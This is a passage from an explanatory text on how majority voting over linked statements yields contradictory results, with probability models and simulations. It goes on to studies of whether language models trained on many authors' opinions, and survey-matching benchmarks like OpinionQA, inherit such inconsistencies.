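Data that combine many people's answers can hide the paradox. Brams and colleagues had no individual ballots for the federal elections of 1980, so they treated 315 congressional districts as if each were a voter. The country elected a Republican president, a Republican Senate and a Democratic House, but only 14.3% of the districts chose that combination, making it the fourth most common of the eight possible. Brams and colleagues suspect that counting by district removes many mixed ballots, so individual ballots might have shown a stronger paradox. Opinion data published only as averages for states or age groups have the same limitation.

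### Ostrogorski's paradox

A related problem arises when people vote for parties instead of policies. Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt named it Ostrogorski's paradox in 1976, after a political scientist who had criticised party-based representation in 1902. Grandi gives a version with five voters, three issues and two parties, the Mountain Party and the Plain Party. Each person votes for the party they agree with on most issues. Two voters agree with the Mountain Party on everything. The other three agree with it on only one issue, different for each voter, so they vote for the Plain Party, which wins by 3 to 2. But on every issue, three of the five voters agree with the Mountain Party. A model that matched majorities here would take the Mountain Party's side on each issue and then support the Plain Party. Unlike the California result, this breaks a rule that every voter follows, which is to support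 the party they agree with on most issues.

### The chance of a contradiction

These examples show that the paradox is possible, but not how common it is. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated how likely contradictory majorities are if people's positions are random. His model covers three statements linked like the farming ones. A consistent person can accept all three, only p, only q, or none. Each person independently takes one of these four positions, and the probability of each position is the same for everyone.

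Suppose three people are each equally likely to hold any of the four positions, independently of one another. There are then 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely combinations. The majorities contradict each other only if one person accepts everything, another accepts only p, and the third accepts only q. Three people can fill these roles in six ways, so the chance is 6/64, or about 9.4%.

In larger groups, the chance of a paradox rises towards 25%. On average, half the population accepts p and half accepts q, so each has an even chance of winning a majority, and both win about a quarter of the time. Only a quarter of people accept r, so a large group almost always rejects it.

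Other probabilities give very different results. The table gives some of List's figures, with the support for each statement calculated from the probabilities of the four positions.

| All three / only p / only q / none | Support for p, q and r | Chance with 3 people | With 101 | With 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% | 50, 50, 25% | 9.4% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 26 / 25 / 25 / 24% | 51, 51, 26% | 9.8% | 33.6% | 54.3% |
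| 24 / 27 / 25 / 24% | 51, 49, 24% | 9.7% | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| 30 / 25 / 25 / 20% | 55, 55, 30% | 11.3% | 71.1% | 99.9% |
| 49 / 20 / 20 / 11% | 69, 69, 49% | 11.8% | 58.0% | 73.7% |
| 51 / 20 / 20 / 9% | 71, 71, 51% | 12.2% | 42.0% | 26.3% |

List proves that, as the group grows, the chance approaches 100% if p and q each have more than half the population's support but r has less than half. It approaches zero if p or q has less than half, or if r has more than half. Support for q differs by only two percentage points between the second and third rows, but the chance approaches 100% in one and zero in the other. The same happens in the last two rows, because support for r is just below half in one and just above half in the other.

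The law of large numbers explains this. The actual shares in a small group can differ widely from the expected ones by chance, but as the group grows they get closer, so a contradiction between the expected majorities will almost certainly appear in the actual ones. If we pick three people at random from the farming population, the chance that their majorities contradict each other is 6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 21.6%. With a thousand people it is practically certain. For surveys of ordinary size, then, how often contradictions occur depends mainly on how often real populations are divided the way the farming population is.

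A rough baseline treats every possible division of a large population among the four positions as equally likely. Majorities then accept both p and q in a quarter of cases, and in half of those a majority also accepts r. The other half, an eighth of all cases, are contradictory. There is no reason to expect real opinions to follow this pattern, but the calculation shows that the contradictory divisions are not a narrow set of special cases.

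### Why agreement between answers matters

As in the second farming population, it matters whether the same people accept p and q. If 60% accept each, between 20% and 60% could accept both, and the majorities contradict each other whenever that share is below half. If people's views on the two statements are independent, the share is 36%. List notes that the risk falls sharply when a person's judgments on p and q are positively correlated. If everyone who is right about one is also right about the other, contradictions never occur.

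This also limits how far the accuracy of large groups can prevent contradictions. List shows that being reliable about p and q isn't enough if people are unreliable about r. Suppose p and q are both true, and each person has a 60% chance of recognizing each one, independently of the other. A large group will almost certainly accept p and accept q. But only 36% of its members will recognize both, so the group will also reject r, even though r is true.

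When p and q are both true, people need more than about a 70.7% chance of being right on each statement for a majority to also accept r, the claim that both are true, because 0.707 × 0.707 is about one half. If p or q is false, the majority's answers are consistent even at 60%, because it rejects both the false statement and r.

The more premises a conclusion depends on, the more likely people must be to recognize each one before most of them accept the conclusion. With three independent premises that are all true, they need about a 79% chance of recognizing each, and with five they need about 87%. List also gives an example in which three people each reject a different one of three premises. Two thirds of the group accept each premise, but everyone rejects the conclusion. A moral view that rests on many separate claims is therefore especially prone to the paradox, unless people who accept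 one of the claims tend to accept the others.

### When people have different tendencies

List's model gives everyone the same probabilities, but Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, let them differ from person to person. In their model, an adversary assigns each person a set of probabilities from a permitted list, trying to make a contradiction as likely as possible. Each person's answers are then drawn independently according to the assigned probabilities. Liu and Xia also consider assignments that make a contradiction as unlikely as possible.

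In both cases, they prove that as the group grows, the chance is exactly zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size, or stays above some fixed positive level. The theorem assumes that each person has at least a small chance of holding any given position. It covers any number of premises, any logical link between the premises and the conclusion, and rules with thresholds other than one half.

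In one of their examples, the list has two entries. The first makes all four positions equally likely. The second gives a 32% chance to each of accepting all three statements, accepting only p and accepting only q, and a 4% chance to accepting none. The chance of a contradiction does not shrink to zero, whichever entries the adversary assigns. In another example, people have either a 64% or a 70% chance of accepting all three statements. Every mixture of the two keeps expected support for r above half, so the chance of a contradiction shrinks exponentially.

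The square-root case is less important in practice. It requires a conclusion that depends on only one premise, so a contradiction can come only from an exact or near tie. For example, an even-sized group might split equally on a premise and on a conclusion equivalent to it, and a tie-breaking rule might count the premise as a yes and the conclusion as a no.

These results support List's conclusions under weaker assumptions. In a large group, the chance of a contradiction depends on the average of people's tendencies, and differences between individuals don't by themselves remove the contradiction. Liu and Xia also settle a question List had left open by proving that this chance does not vanish as the group grows when the four positions are equally likely. List's calculations had suggested that it approaches 25%.

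### Simulations of diverse and polarised groups

Real debates involve more than three statements. In *Inconsistent belief aggregation in diverse and polarised groups*, Kopecky and Betz (2024) simulated groups of 51 people who each judged 20 statements true or false. Their program generated a network of arguments connecting the statements, and each simulated person's judgments were consistent with all of these arguments. The program then took a majority vote on each statement and checked whether the combined result was also consistent with the arguments.

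The number of arguments varied between networks. The least constrained networks allowed 4,096 consistent combinations of answers out of roughly one million, and the most constrained allowed only 16. Kopecky and Betz tested about 10,800 groups with different levels of opinion diversity and about 10,700 with different levels of polarisation.

They sorted people into clusters with similar views and measured diversity as the chance that two random draws from the group come from different clusters. With the three farming groups as clusters, this chance is 1 − (0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.66, which is almost the highest possible with three clusters. They measured polarisation by how much the distances between people's positions vary. It is lowest when everyone agrees and highest when a group consists of two equal camps that disagree about everything. The table shows the share of groups whose majority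 answers were consistent.

| Score | Consistent, by diversity | Consistent, by polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 95% | 92% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 82% | 28% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 44% | 30% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 29% | 79% |

The risk of a paradox rises steadily with diversity. Moderately polarised groups contradicted themselves about 70% of the time, as often as the most diverse ones. Kopecky and Betz conclude that high diversity creates a serious risk and polarisation does not, but their conclusion about polarisation holds only when it is very high.

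Kopecky and Betz attribute the pattern to cluster size. When more than half of a group agree on most statements, they determine the majority answer on those statements. These answers are consistent with one another because each person in the cluster is consistent, so any contradiction must involve at least one of the remaining statements. A diverse group has many small clusters, and different combinations of them form the majority on different statements, as different pairs of groups do in the farming example. The effect doesn't require a majority with identical views on everything, which existed in only 2% of the groups in the diversity runs and 15% in the polarisation runs.

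In the most diverse groups, tighter networks made contradictions more common, even though their additional arguments rule out more positions. Kopecky and Betz suggest that a diverse group's majority answers are consistent partly by luck, which is less likely when fewer combinations of answers are consistent. Discussion that adds arguments without bringing people's views closer together could therefore fail to reduce contradictions.

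The percentages are not estimates for real populations. The simulations deliberately covered all levels of diversity and polarisation evenly, whereas most groups drawn at random from the consistent positions would have had medium diversity and low polarisation. Every simulated person also had an opinion on every statement and accepted every argument. The results do indicate which kinds of population deserve more checking. A developer who pools answers from many cultures or political traditions may have more reason to worry than one who surveys two opposed, internally united camps.

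### Evidence from real opinions

None of these models can show how often real majorities contradict each other. Liu and Xia wrote in 2021 that a lack of datasets had limited empirical studies, because many standard applications, such as court decisions, are infrequent and sensitive. The California ballots show how large collections of individual answers can reveal positions that nobody held, but the three bond issues had no agreed logical link, so their result can't count as a contradiction.

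To measure how often a survey produces contradictory majorities, a researcher would need evidence that respondents accept the link between the questions, and would have to separate out those who contradict themselves. Otherwise, some of the inconsistency in the majority answers might come from those respondents instead of from combining the answers. List assumes that everyone is consistent, and notes that this makes contradictory majorities less likely.

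There are a few possible cases in historical votes. Brams and colleagues discuss one from August 1846, when the US House of Representatives considered $2 million to help President Polk negotiate a settlement with Mexico. Some members wanted to add the Wilmot Proviso, which would have banned slavery in any land acquired from Mexico. The political scientist William Riker reconstructed how eight groups of members ranked the money with the ban, the money without it, and doing nothing. On his account, a majority of 93 to 79 preferred the money with the ban to the money without it. About three quarters preferred the money without the ban to doing nothing, and about 107 of the 172 members preferred doing nothing to the money with the ban. The majority preferences were therefore circular, although each group's ranking was consistent. This evidence is indirect because it depends on Riker's reconstruction,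 and he could not determine the full ranking for two of the smaller groups.

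## Language models trained on simulated societies

A simulated population avoids the problem of survey respondents who contradict themselves, because the experimenter decides what every member believes. In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) trained language models on texts by simulated authors, each with consistent beliefs, and checked whether the models' beliefs were consistent too.

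A language model learns to predict words, so the probability it gives a word tends towards that word's frequency in similar training texts. Betz and Richardson inferred that a model's confidence in a sentence should follow the share of authors who assert it, whatever those authors say about other sentences. The model would then be doing distribution matching without any developer having intended it.

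They started from two contradictions in real models. XLM-RoBERTa placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. Delphi, a model trained on moral judgments, answered that it is wrong to hurt the cat so that the dog can survive, wrong to hurt the dog so that the cat can survive, and wrong to let both die. Different people might accept different pairs of these verdicts, as in the farming example. But writers seldom disagree about whether Paris is north of Warsaw, so the contradiction about the cities probably has another cause.

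### The authors and their texts

The experiment used an artificial language with 200 names and two relation words. Betz and Richardson suggest reading the names as tennis players and the relations as "taller than" and "smaller than", with no two players the same height. Every sentence compares two players. The language has no "and", "or" or "if", but it contains minimally inconsistent sets of three sentences, such as "1 is taller than 2", "2 is taller than 3" and "3 is taller than 1". Three authors with different rankings are enough to give each of these sentences a majority.

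| Author's ranking, tallest first | 1 taller than 2? | 2 taller than 3? | 3 taller than 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2, 3, 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3, 1, 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share saying yes | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Each simulated author ranked some of the 200 players and had no opinion about the rest. The societies had 5, 15 or 25 authors, who all accepted a background ranking that covered none, a quarter, half or three quarters of the players. In half the societies, authors could state any comparison they believed, while in the others they could compare only players within about 50 places of each other in their own ranking. These settings give 24 types of society, and Betz and Richardson created five of each, or 120 in all.

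Each society's authors contributed equally to a collection of 101,000 short texts. Each author wrote only what he believed, and his texts contained arguments such as "player 2 is taller than player 1, player 1 is taller than player 9, so player 2 is taller than player 9." For each society, Betz and Richardson trained a separate T5 language model from random weights, using only that society's texts. They trained it to fill in blanked-out words and to continue a text from its opening.

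They measured the model's beliefs by giving it sentences with the relation blanked out, such as "player 1 ___ player 2". They treated the probability the model assigned to "taller than" as its degree of belief that player 1 is taller.

### How closely the models followed the vote

Betz and Richardson compared these degrees of belief with vote shares, using random samples of 1,000 sentences. An author's vote on a sentence was 1 if he could assert it, 0 if he could assert its negation, and 0.5 if he was silent. A sentence's vote share was the average of these votes.

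The model's degree of belief was close to the vote share when most authors had expressed a view, but the two could differ substantially when many were silent, especially in societies with few authors or limited reach. The match was closest where nearly everyone expressed a view and reach was limited. Authors with limited reach had fewer different things to say, so each sentence appeared about twice as often in the texts. A model may therefore match opinion less closely on questions that its training texts seldom address.

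The models' beliefs were often inconsistent by Betz and Richardson's measure. Some models broke up to one in five of the transitivity constraints, which forbid believing all three sentences in a circle like the one above. Models that broke more constraints tended to be trained on societies whose vote shares also broke more, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson conclude, "for lack of an alternative explanation", that aggregation caused the inconsistencies.

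A correlation of 0.54 means that the vote shares account for about 29% of the variation between models. Strong disagreement between authors makes the vote shares more circular, but it also makes the texts harder to learn, so poor training might instead explain why the models contradict themselves. The sentence-by-sentence match is better evidence, because a model whose degrees of belief equal the vote shares must break exactly the constraints that the vote shares break.

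### What counts as a violation

Degrees of belief don't contradict each other the way yes-or-no answers do, so Betz and Richardson needed a rule for when the degrees of belief in three jointly inconsistent sentences are too high together. They took one from fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be partly true. The three sentences violate the rule if the two lowest degrees add up to more than 1, and the size of the violation is the excess over 1.

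The three tennis authors produce a violation, because 2/3 + 2/3 exceeds 1 by 1/3. But these degrees are averages of consistent positions, so they are coherent as probabilities. In any ranking, one or two of the three sentences are true, so probability theory requires only that the three degrees sum to between 1 and 2.

| Degrees of belief | Sum of the two lowest | Violation? | Coherent as probabilities? | Consistent when rounded to yes or no? |
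|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 | 1.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 1.33 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | Yes | No | No |

The second row counts as a violation although it meets both of the other standards. Betz and Richardson's example of a violation, with degrees of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, is also coherent as probabilities, since the total is exactly 2. But every contradictory majority violates the rule, because three degrees above one half always do. Even the worst models would therefore have contradicted themselves on at most one in five of these triples if they had answered yes or no.

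If every author has expressed a view, the degrees of belief of a model that reproduced the vote shares perfectly would accurately summarize its society's opinions. As with the farming percentages, a contradiction would appear only after rounding. Contradictions between the degrees themselves would need another cause, which may be overconfidence. Betz and Richardson found that most of their models had degrees of belief more extreme than the vote shares. If a model raised each 2/3 to 0.8, the total would be 2.4, which no consistent set of probabilities for those claims allows.

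Scoring silence creates another problem in the societies with limited reach. Suppose an author ranks player 1 forty places above player 2, and player 2 forty places above player 3. He can state both comparisons, but players 1 and 3 are too far apart for him to compare, so "3 is taller than 1" gets a score of 0.5. The degrees are then 1, 1 and 0.5, which violate the constraint even though the author is consistent. For an author who ranks all 200 players, this happens in about one constraint in 16. So some of the violations in these societies' vote shares come from the scoring rather than from disagreement. Betz and Richardson report that models were less coherent when the texts left out conclusions the authors believed, and also when the authors were more diverse.

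### Training a model on its own inferences

Betz and Richardson then tried to remove the inconsistencies without outside correction. Their procedure imitates reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by revising general principles and particular judgments against each other until they fit. It keeps only the idea of making many small revisions, each prompted by a logical check of a few beliefs.

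1. A program selects sentences that the model strongly believes and makes 200 prompts from them.
2. The model continues each prompt, producing five texts, each with a score based on how probable the model finds it.
3. The program splits the texts into sentences and discards malformed ones. It keeps only sentences from texts with at least six well-formed sentences and a score in the top 15%.
4. The program blanks out the relation word in each remaining sentence and trains the model to fill it in.

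The loop ran for 600 rounds, four separate times for each model.

Suppose a model believes that 1 is taller than 2, that 2 is taller than 3, and that 3 is taller than 1. If a prompt contains the first two sentences, the model may continue with "1 is taller than 3", even though it disbelieves that sentence, because its training texts contained many arguments of that form. Training on the new sentence then raises the model's degree of belief in it. Betz and Richardson found that the models sometimes wrote sentences in which they had a low degree of belief, and that the sentences they wrote followed from earlier ones far more often than they contradicted them. Which belief the model gives up depends on which two the prompt contains, much as the order of the questions decided the outcome in the farming example.

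In societies with 15 authors, high diversity and limited reach, the share of broken constraints fell from roughly 15% to less than 4%. The improvement was generally larger where the authors disagreed more and where the model was initially more inconsistent. As a baseline, Betz and Richardson ran the same loop with texts from the original collection instead of the model's own texts. This produced no comparable improvement, so extra training alone does not explain the result.

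A model could also reduce its violations by becoming less confident overall, since three degrees of belief of 0.5 break no constraint. This may explain part of the early improvement, because overconfident models became much less confident at the start of self-training. Their confidence then rose again while violations continued to fall, which suggests that their beliefs were also becoming more consistent.

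The beliefs changed less and less as the loop continued, and seemed to converge. But nothing in the loop refers back to the authors, and the models that were most inconsistent at first moved furthest from their original beliefs. The final ranking could be an unheld position, and its consistency is not evidence that it represents the society.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of related methods in which models improve without outside feedback. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log of its joint probability when the model gives each answer in light of the others. One way to increase coherence is to repeatedly pick a question and answer it again given the current answers to the others. They prove that, when some correct answers are available as a guide and the model's initial probabilities closely match the source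 of the data, preferring coherent sets gives the best accuracy guarantee of a certain worst-case kind.

Under their definition, more coherent answers can match a divided population less accurately. If a model's probabilities matched the joint distribution of the farming population, the most coherent set of answers would be the 40% group's position, which the global plurality rule also chooses. Qiu and colleagues measure accuracy question by question, by how often an answer matches one drawn from the source. By that measure, the contradictory majority answers score 66.7% and the 40% group's position scores 60%. The majority answers also do better by the Hamming distance.

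### Degrees of belief in the 2023 paper

The companion paper, Betz and Richardson's *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), tests whether such models' degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. It uses the same artificial language and 60 new text collections, each by 15 authors. It also measures conditional beliefs, meaning a model's degree of belief in a sentence after reading certain others.

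Before self-training, the model clearly failed two of the tests. The first requires that the order of the sentences the model has just read make no difference. The second requires that the probability of two sentences together be the same whichever one is considered first, so P(A|B)P(B) must equal P(B|A)P(A). Self-training substantially reduced both kinds of failure.

Averaging consistent authors can't produce these failures alone. The failures suggest that the models learned how common each belief was better than they learned which beliefs go together. The models did pass a test requiring the probabilities of a sentence and its negation to add up to 1, but this is easy here because the two probabilities belong to the two words that can fill the same blank.

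The 2023 paper also replaces the transitivity rule with a new one. If two premises imply a conclusion, the degree of belief in the conclusion must be at least the product of the degrees of belief in the premises. Before self-training, some models broke this rule in more than 15% of cases. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that the rule is an additional constraint, not a law of probability. The three tennis authors break it too. Two of the three accept "1 is taller than 2" and two accept "2 is taller than 3", which gives a product of 4/9, but only one accepts that 1 is taller than 3. Probability theory requires only that belief in the conclusion be at least the sum of the beliefs in the premises minus 1, which here is exactly 1/3. The new rule therefore does not answer the objection to the 2022 measure, but the failures on order and joint probability are incoherent by any standard.

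In the paper's last experiment, Betz and Richardson taught each model a new fact that contradicted something every simulated author in its training data believed. When self-training continued, the models accepted the fact and adjusted related beliefs without becoming much less consistent. When the researchers replaced the self-generated texts with the model's earlier beliefs, violations of transitivity more than quadrupled. If these results carry over to real models, directly correcting one of a model's answers could create new contradictions elsewhere.

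### From tennis players to real texts

Betz and Richardson say they do not know whether the results carry over to real language models. The simulated societies' language is barely complex enough to allow a discursive dilemma, whereas English has many ways of saying the same thing. The societies also have no ground truth, so the experiment can't show whether self-training makes beliefs more accurate. In their 2022 paper, they leave open how much aggregation contributes to the contradictions of real models, and they call for systematic tests on models of different designs and sizes. A summary on their research group's website, DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, is less cautious. It presents the experiments as confirming that large language models get their initial judgments by aggregation and that the resulting dilemmas can explain their inconsistencies.

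In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give each solution 50% of the probability. When the wrong solutions all followed one systematic false rule, the correct solution received between 43.5% and 48.8%, and its share came closer to 50% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. The largest model trained on random errors gave the correct solution 59%.

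Frequency matching thus also occurs outside Betz and Richardson's language and in models other than T5. Opposing moral views each have their own internal logic, so they resemble the systematic rule more than the random errors, and we might expect training to preserve their shares instead of filtering one out. But Krestnikov also found a single false rule that lost some of its share, and could not fully explain why. The problems were mathematical, so the result is only an analogy for moral views.

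A model can match the frequency of each statement and still represent which statements occur together. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, trained a small model on an "incoherent encyclopedia" by three types of author. Type A believed one set of statements, type B believed another, and type O believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article had one author, who was not identified to the model. The model produced articles of each type in nearly the right proportions. Of these, 31% fitted an A author, 33% a B author, and 36% only an O author. A simple classifier could identify the type of author 98% of the time from the model's internal state after five statements.

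The model contradicted itself between articles but could write as a single author within one, because it had learned the joint distribution. Andreas argues that we shouldn't expect such a model to have beliefs of its own, since beliefs exist only for the authors it imitates in a given context.

This suggests that the contradictions in the 2022 experiment might instead have come from how the model was questioned. Betz and Richardson asked about each sentence with no surrounding text, so nothing indicated which author the model should imitate. Even a model that had perfectly learned every author's ranking would have answered with vote shares. The contradictions may disappear when a conversation gives the model a viewpoint to keep to. However, the 2023 failures on conditional beliefs show that the tennis models had not learned the joint distribution perfectly, so the method of questioning cannot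 fully explain their behavior.

### Tests of moral and political answers

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested whether newer models' moral and political answers are consistent. Most have a model compare two options at a time, then check whether its choices fit a ranking.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that the chance of circular preferences fell as models grew, to below 1% in the largest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models on four subjects, including policy. For each model and subject, the researchers fitted a single ranking to some of the choices and used it to predict the others. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time overall and 92.1% on policy. The choices also passed checks for transitivity.

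*Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that fitting a ranking to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy a test. It instead varied outcomes step by step, so that a model with coherent values should favour each one more strongly than the last. Models often did not. A small model that reasoned before answering scored 58.2%, while two larger models that did not reason scored 54.1% and 41.3%. If reasoning matters more than size, some of the incoherence may come from answering too quickly, and would be weak evidence about the opinions in the training data.

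*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) bears most directly on aggregation. Wasson and colleagues gave five widely used models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which violation was worse. Each model judged 12 sets of pairs, covering six levels of severity with the two stories in either order. They read the probability of each choice from the model's first word and applied three standards.

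| Standard | What the probabilities must fit | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | One ranking, with at least a 50% chance of following it on each pair | 36 of 60 |
| Strict | One ranking, with at least a 90% chance of following it on each pair | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture | A random choice among several rankings | 13 of 60 |

The vote shares of the three tennis authors would fail the weak standard, because no single ranking agrees with all three majorities, but they would pass the mixture standard, because they come from a mixture of three rankings. Any population of consistent people produces shares that pass it. If the models' contradictions came only from faithfully reproducing such shares, all 60 sets would have passed the mixture standard, but only 13 did, far fewer than passed the weak standard.

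The simplest form of aggregation therefore can't account for these results. Aggregation could still contribute, since later training might make a model more decisive than the population and push its probabilities outside what any mixture allows. Wasson and colleagues also found a cause unrelated to disagreement between people, which is the order of the stories. Reversing it changed a model's ranking, or the way it failed to have one, in 26 of 30 cases.

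Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, as many evaluations do. Four of the five models now passed both the weak and the mixture standards, and their rankings were almost the same. But the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of the rankings those models had produced in individual sets, so averaging can overstate how consistent a model is. All five models were run without reasoning, which may have made them less consistent than they are in ordinary use.

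Other studies compare a model's answers to different versions of the same question. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that reversing the order of the options changed a model's verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous moral scenarios. Training the model on moral arguments, with rewards it generated itself, reduced this to 6.6%. But the model still sided with whoever was telling the story almost as often, even when given the same conflict from both sides (44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% before training). As with the tennis models, self-training improved consistency, but here the gain on one test did not extend to the other. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) examines a similar weakness by pairing moral questions with negated versions.

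Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three models to judge moral scenarios from a single ethical viewpoint, such as utilitarianism. They translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. In some combinations of scenario and viewpoint, up to 78% of the pairs contained a contradiction. Each scenario had only three versions per viewpoint, and two of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the figure is weak evidence about the strongest models.

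A discursive dilemma needs at least three statements, so it can't explain a model that gives opposite answers to the same question. A model that always gave the majority answer would never do this. Drawing answers at random in the population's proportions could produce such reversals, but then they shouldn't depend systematically on the order or wording of the question.

None of these studies isolates aggregation as the cause of contradictions in a current model. That would require a model trained in large part on texts from a population whose joint distribution of opinions is known. Researchers could then test the model on sets of three linked questions, comparing sets where the population's majority answers contradict each other with similar sets where those answers are consistent. If aggregation causes the contradictions, the model should contradict itself more often on the first kind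 of set, whereas sensitivity to wording should affect both kinds equally.

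## Matching opinion surveys one question at a time

Researchers often compare a model's answers with opinion surveys, using a method established by two collections of survey questions, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. The standard comparisons treat each question separately, so they cannot detect whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, even when the survey includes linked questions.

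### How OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA score a model

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked the US public in 15 polls. For each question, they compared the share of respondents who chose each answer with the probability a model gave that answer. The closer the two distributions are, the higher the model scores on that question. Its overall score is the average across questions.

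They measured closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which is how much probability has to move, multiplied by how far it has to go, to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" (1) to "not at all" (4), and every respondent chooses the first. A model that always chooses the second option is at a distance of 1, and a model that always chooses the last is at a distance of 3. With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score for a question is

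score = 1 − distance / (N − 1).

The first model scores 0.67 and the second scores 0. On a yes-or-no question, the distance is the difference between the two shares of yes answers. The table applies the score to the farming population, where 70% accept p, 60% accept q and 30% accept r.

| Model | p | q | r | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes in the population's proportions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
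| Always gives the majority answer | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Always gives the 40% group's answers | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.60 |

The highest-scoring model contradicts itself in 46.8% of separate draws, the second-highest always contradicts itself, and the only model that never does scores lowest.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They used a different measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options, but they also calculated it for each question and then averaged the results. They acknowledge that using one distribution per country leaves out the variety of opinion within that country.

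Their results show why researchers began with single questions. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, an Anthropic model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, although 41.2% of Americans and about 83% of Russians chose it. Santurkar and colleagues found that one OpenAI model expressed over 99% approval of Joe Biden. A model that misses single-question shares by this much cannot have the right joint distribution either, so matching those shares is a reasonable first requirement.

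Santurkar and colleagues warned that OpinionQA was "not … a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized", partly because exactly matching US opinion may not be desirable. They also made one comparison across topics, checking which demographic group a model most resembled on each. Some generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion. This comparison can reveal an unusual mixture of views, but not whether any individual holds it, because it compares the model with group averages. More recent work, such as *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of public opinion in Asia, still compares distributions question by question.

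### Populations that the scores cannot distinguish

Suppose a survey asks only about p and q. The two farming populations described earlier then give identical results.

| p | q | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 30% | 60% |
| Yes | No | 40% | 10% |
| No | Yes | 30% | 0% |
| No | No | 0% | 30% |
| **Total accepting p** | | **70%** | **70%** |
| **Total accepting q** | | **60%** | **60%** |

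A model could get a perfect score on both questions without anyone knowing which population it resembles, even though most of the second population thinks factory farming is wrong and most of the first does not.

These populations have the smallest and largest possible overlap. If 70% accept p and 60% accept q, at least 30% must accept both, because the two shares add up to 130%. At most 60% can accept both, because only 60% accept q. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives an example from survey data. Given the shares of Americans with credit-card debt and with car loans, anywhere from 0% to 40.6% could have had both. The actual figure was 28.0%.

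Adding r to the farming survey would distinguish the populations, since consistent people accept r exactly when they accept both p and q. But surveys seldom include a question that shows how many people accept both of two other claims. Even when they do, a model can match all three shares by drawing each answer separately.

Pew recorded which answers came from the same person. Santurkar and colleagues discarded those links when they reduced each question's answers to percentages. Wu and Xiao later used the linked records, which remain available through OpinionQA.

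### Distributional pluralism and methods that aim for it

Matching the shares is now an explicit goal for some developers. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways for a model to reflect disagreement. It could present the range of reasonable views, adopt a particular perspective when asked, or give answers in the proportions in which a population gives them. They called the third *distributional pluralism*. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, express it as

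P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g).

For a question x and a population g, the model's probability of giving answer y should be close to the share of people in g who give that answer. If x were a whole questionnaire and y a complete set of answers, the model would have to match the joint distribution of answers across all the questions. Most studies apply this criterion to single questions, so the model only has to match the distribution of answers to each question separately.

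Wu and Bodhwani show that a similar problem arises with groups. In their example, two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses the two figures still gets the overall 50% right. If we treat group membership as the answer to another question, this is the same as the farming problem, because the totals are correct but the model attributes the views to the wrong people.

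Several methods from 2025 and 2026 pursue distributional pluralism directly. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a Llama model with about a billion parameters on OpinionQA. The training penalty for each question was lowest when the model's probabilities equalled the shares of respondents who chose each answer. On questions the model had not seen, the mean distance from public opinion fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 afterwards. The penalty did not depend on which answers came from the same person.

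Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, corrected the models' output without changing the models. They learned a formula that adjusts the probability of each answer option, then rescaled the results to add up to 100%. This improved alignment with survey responses by 16.3% on average, and one to ten example distributions could be enough to learn the correction. Because the formula adjusts each question separately, it can't add information about which opinions go together.

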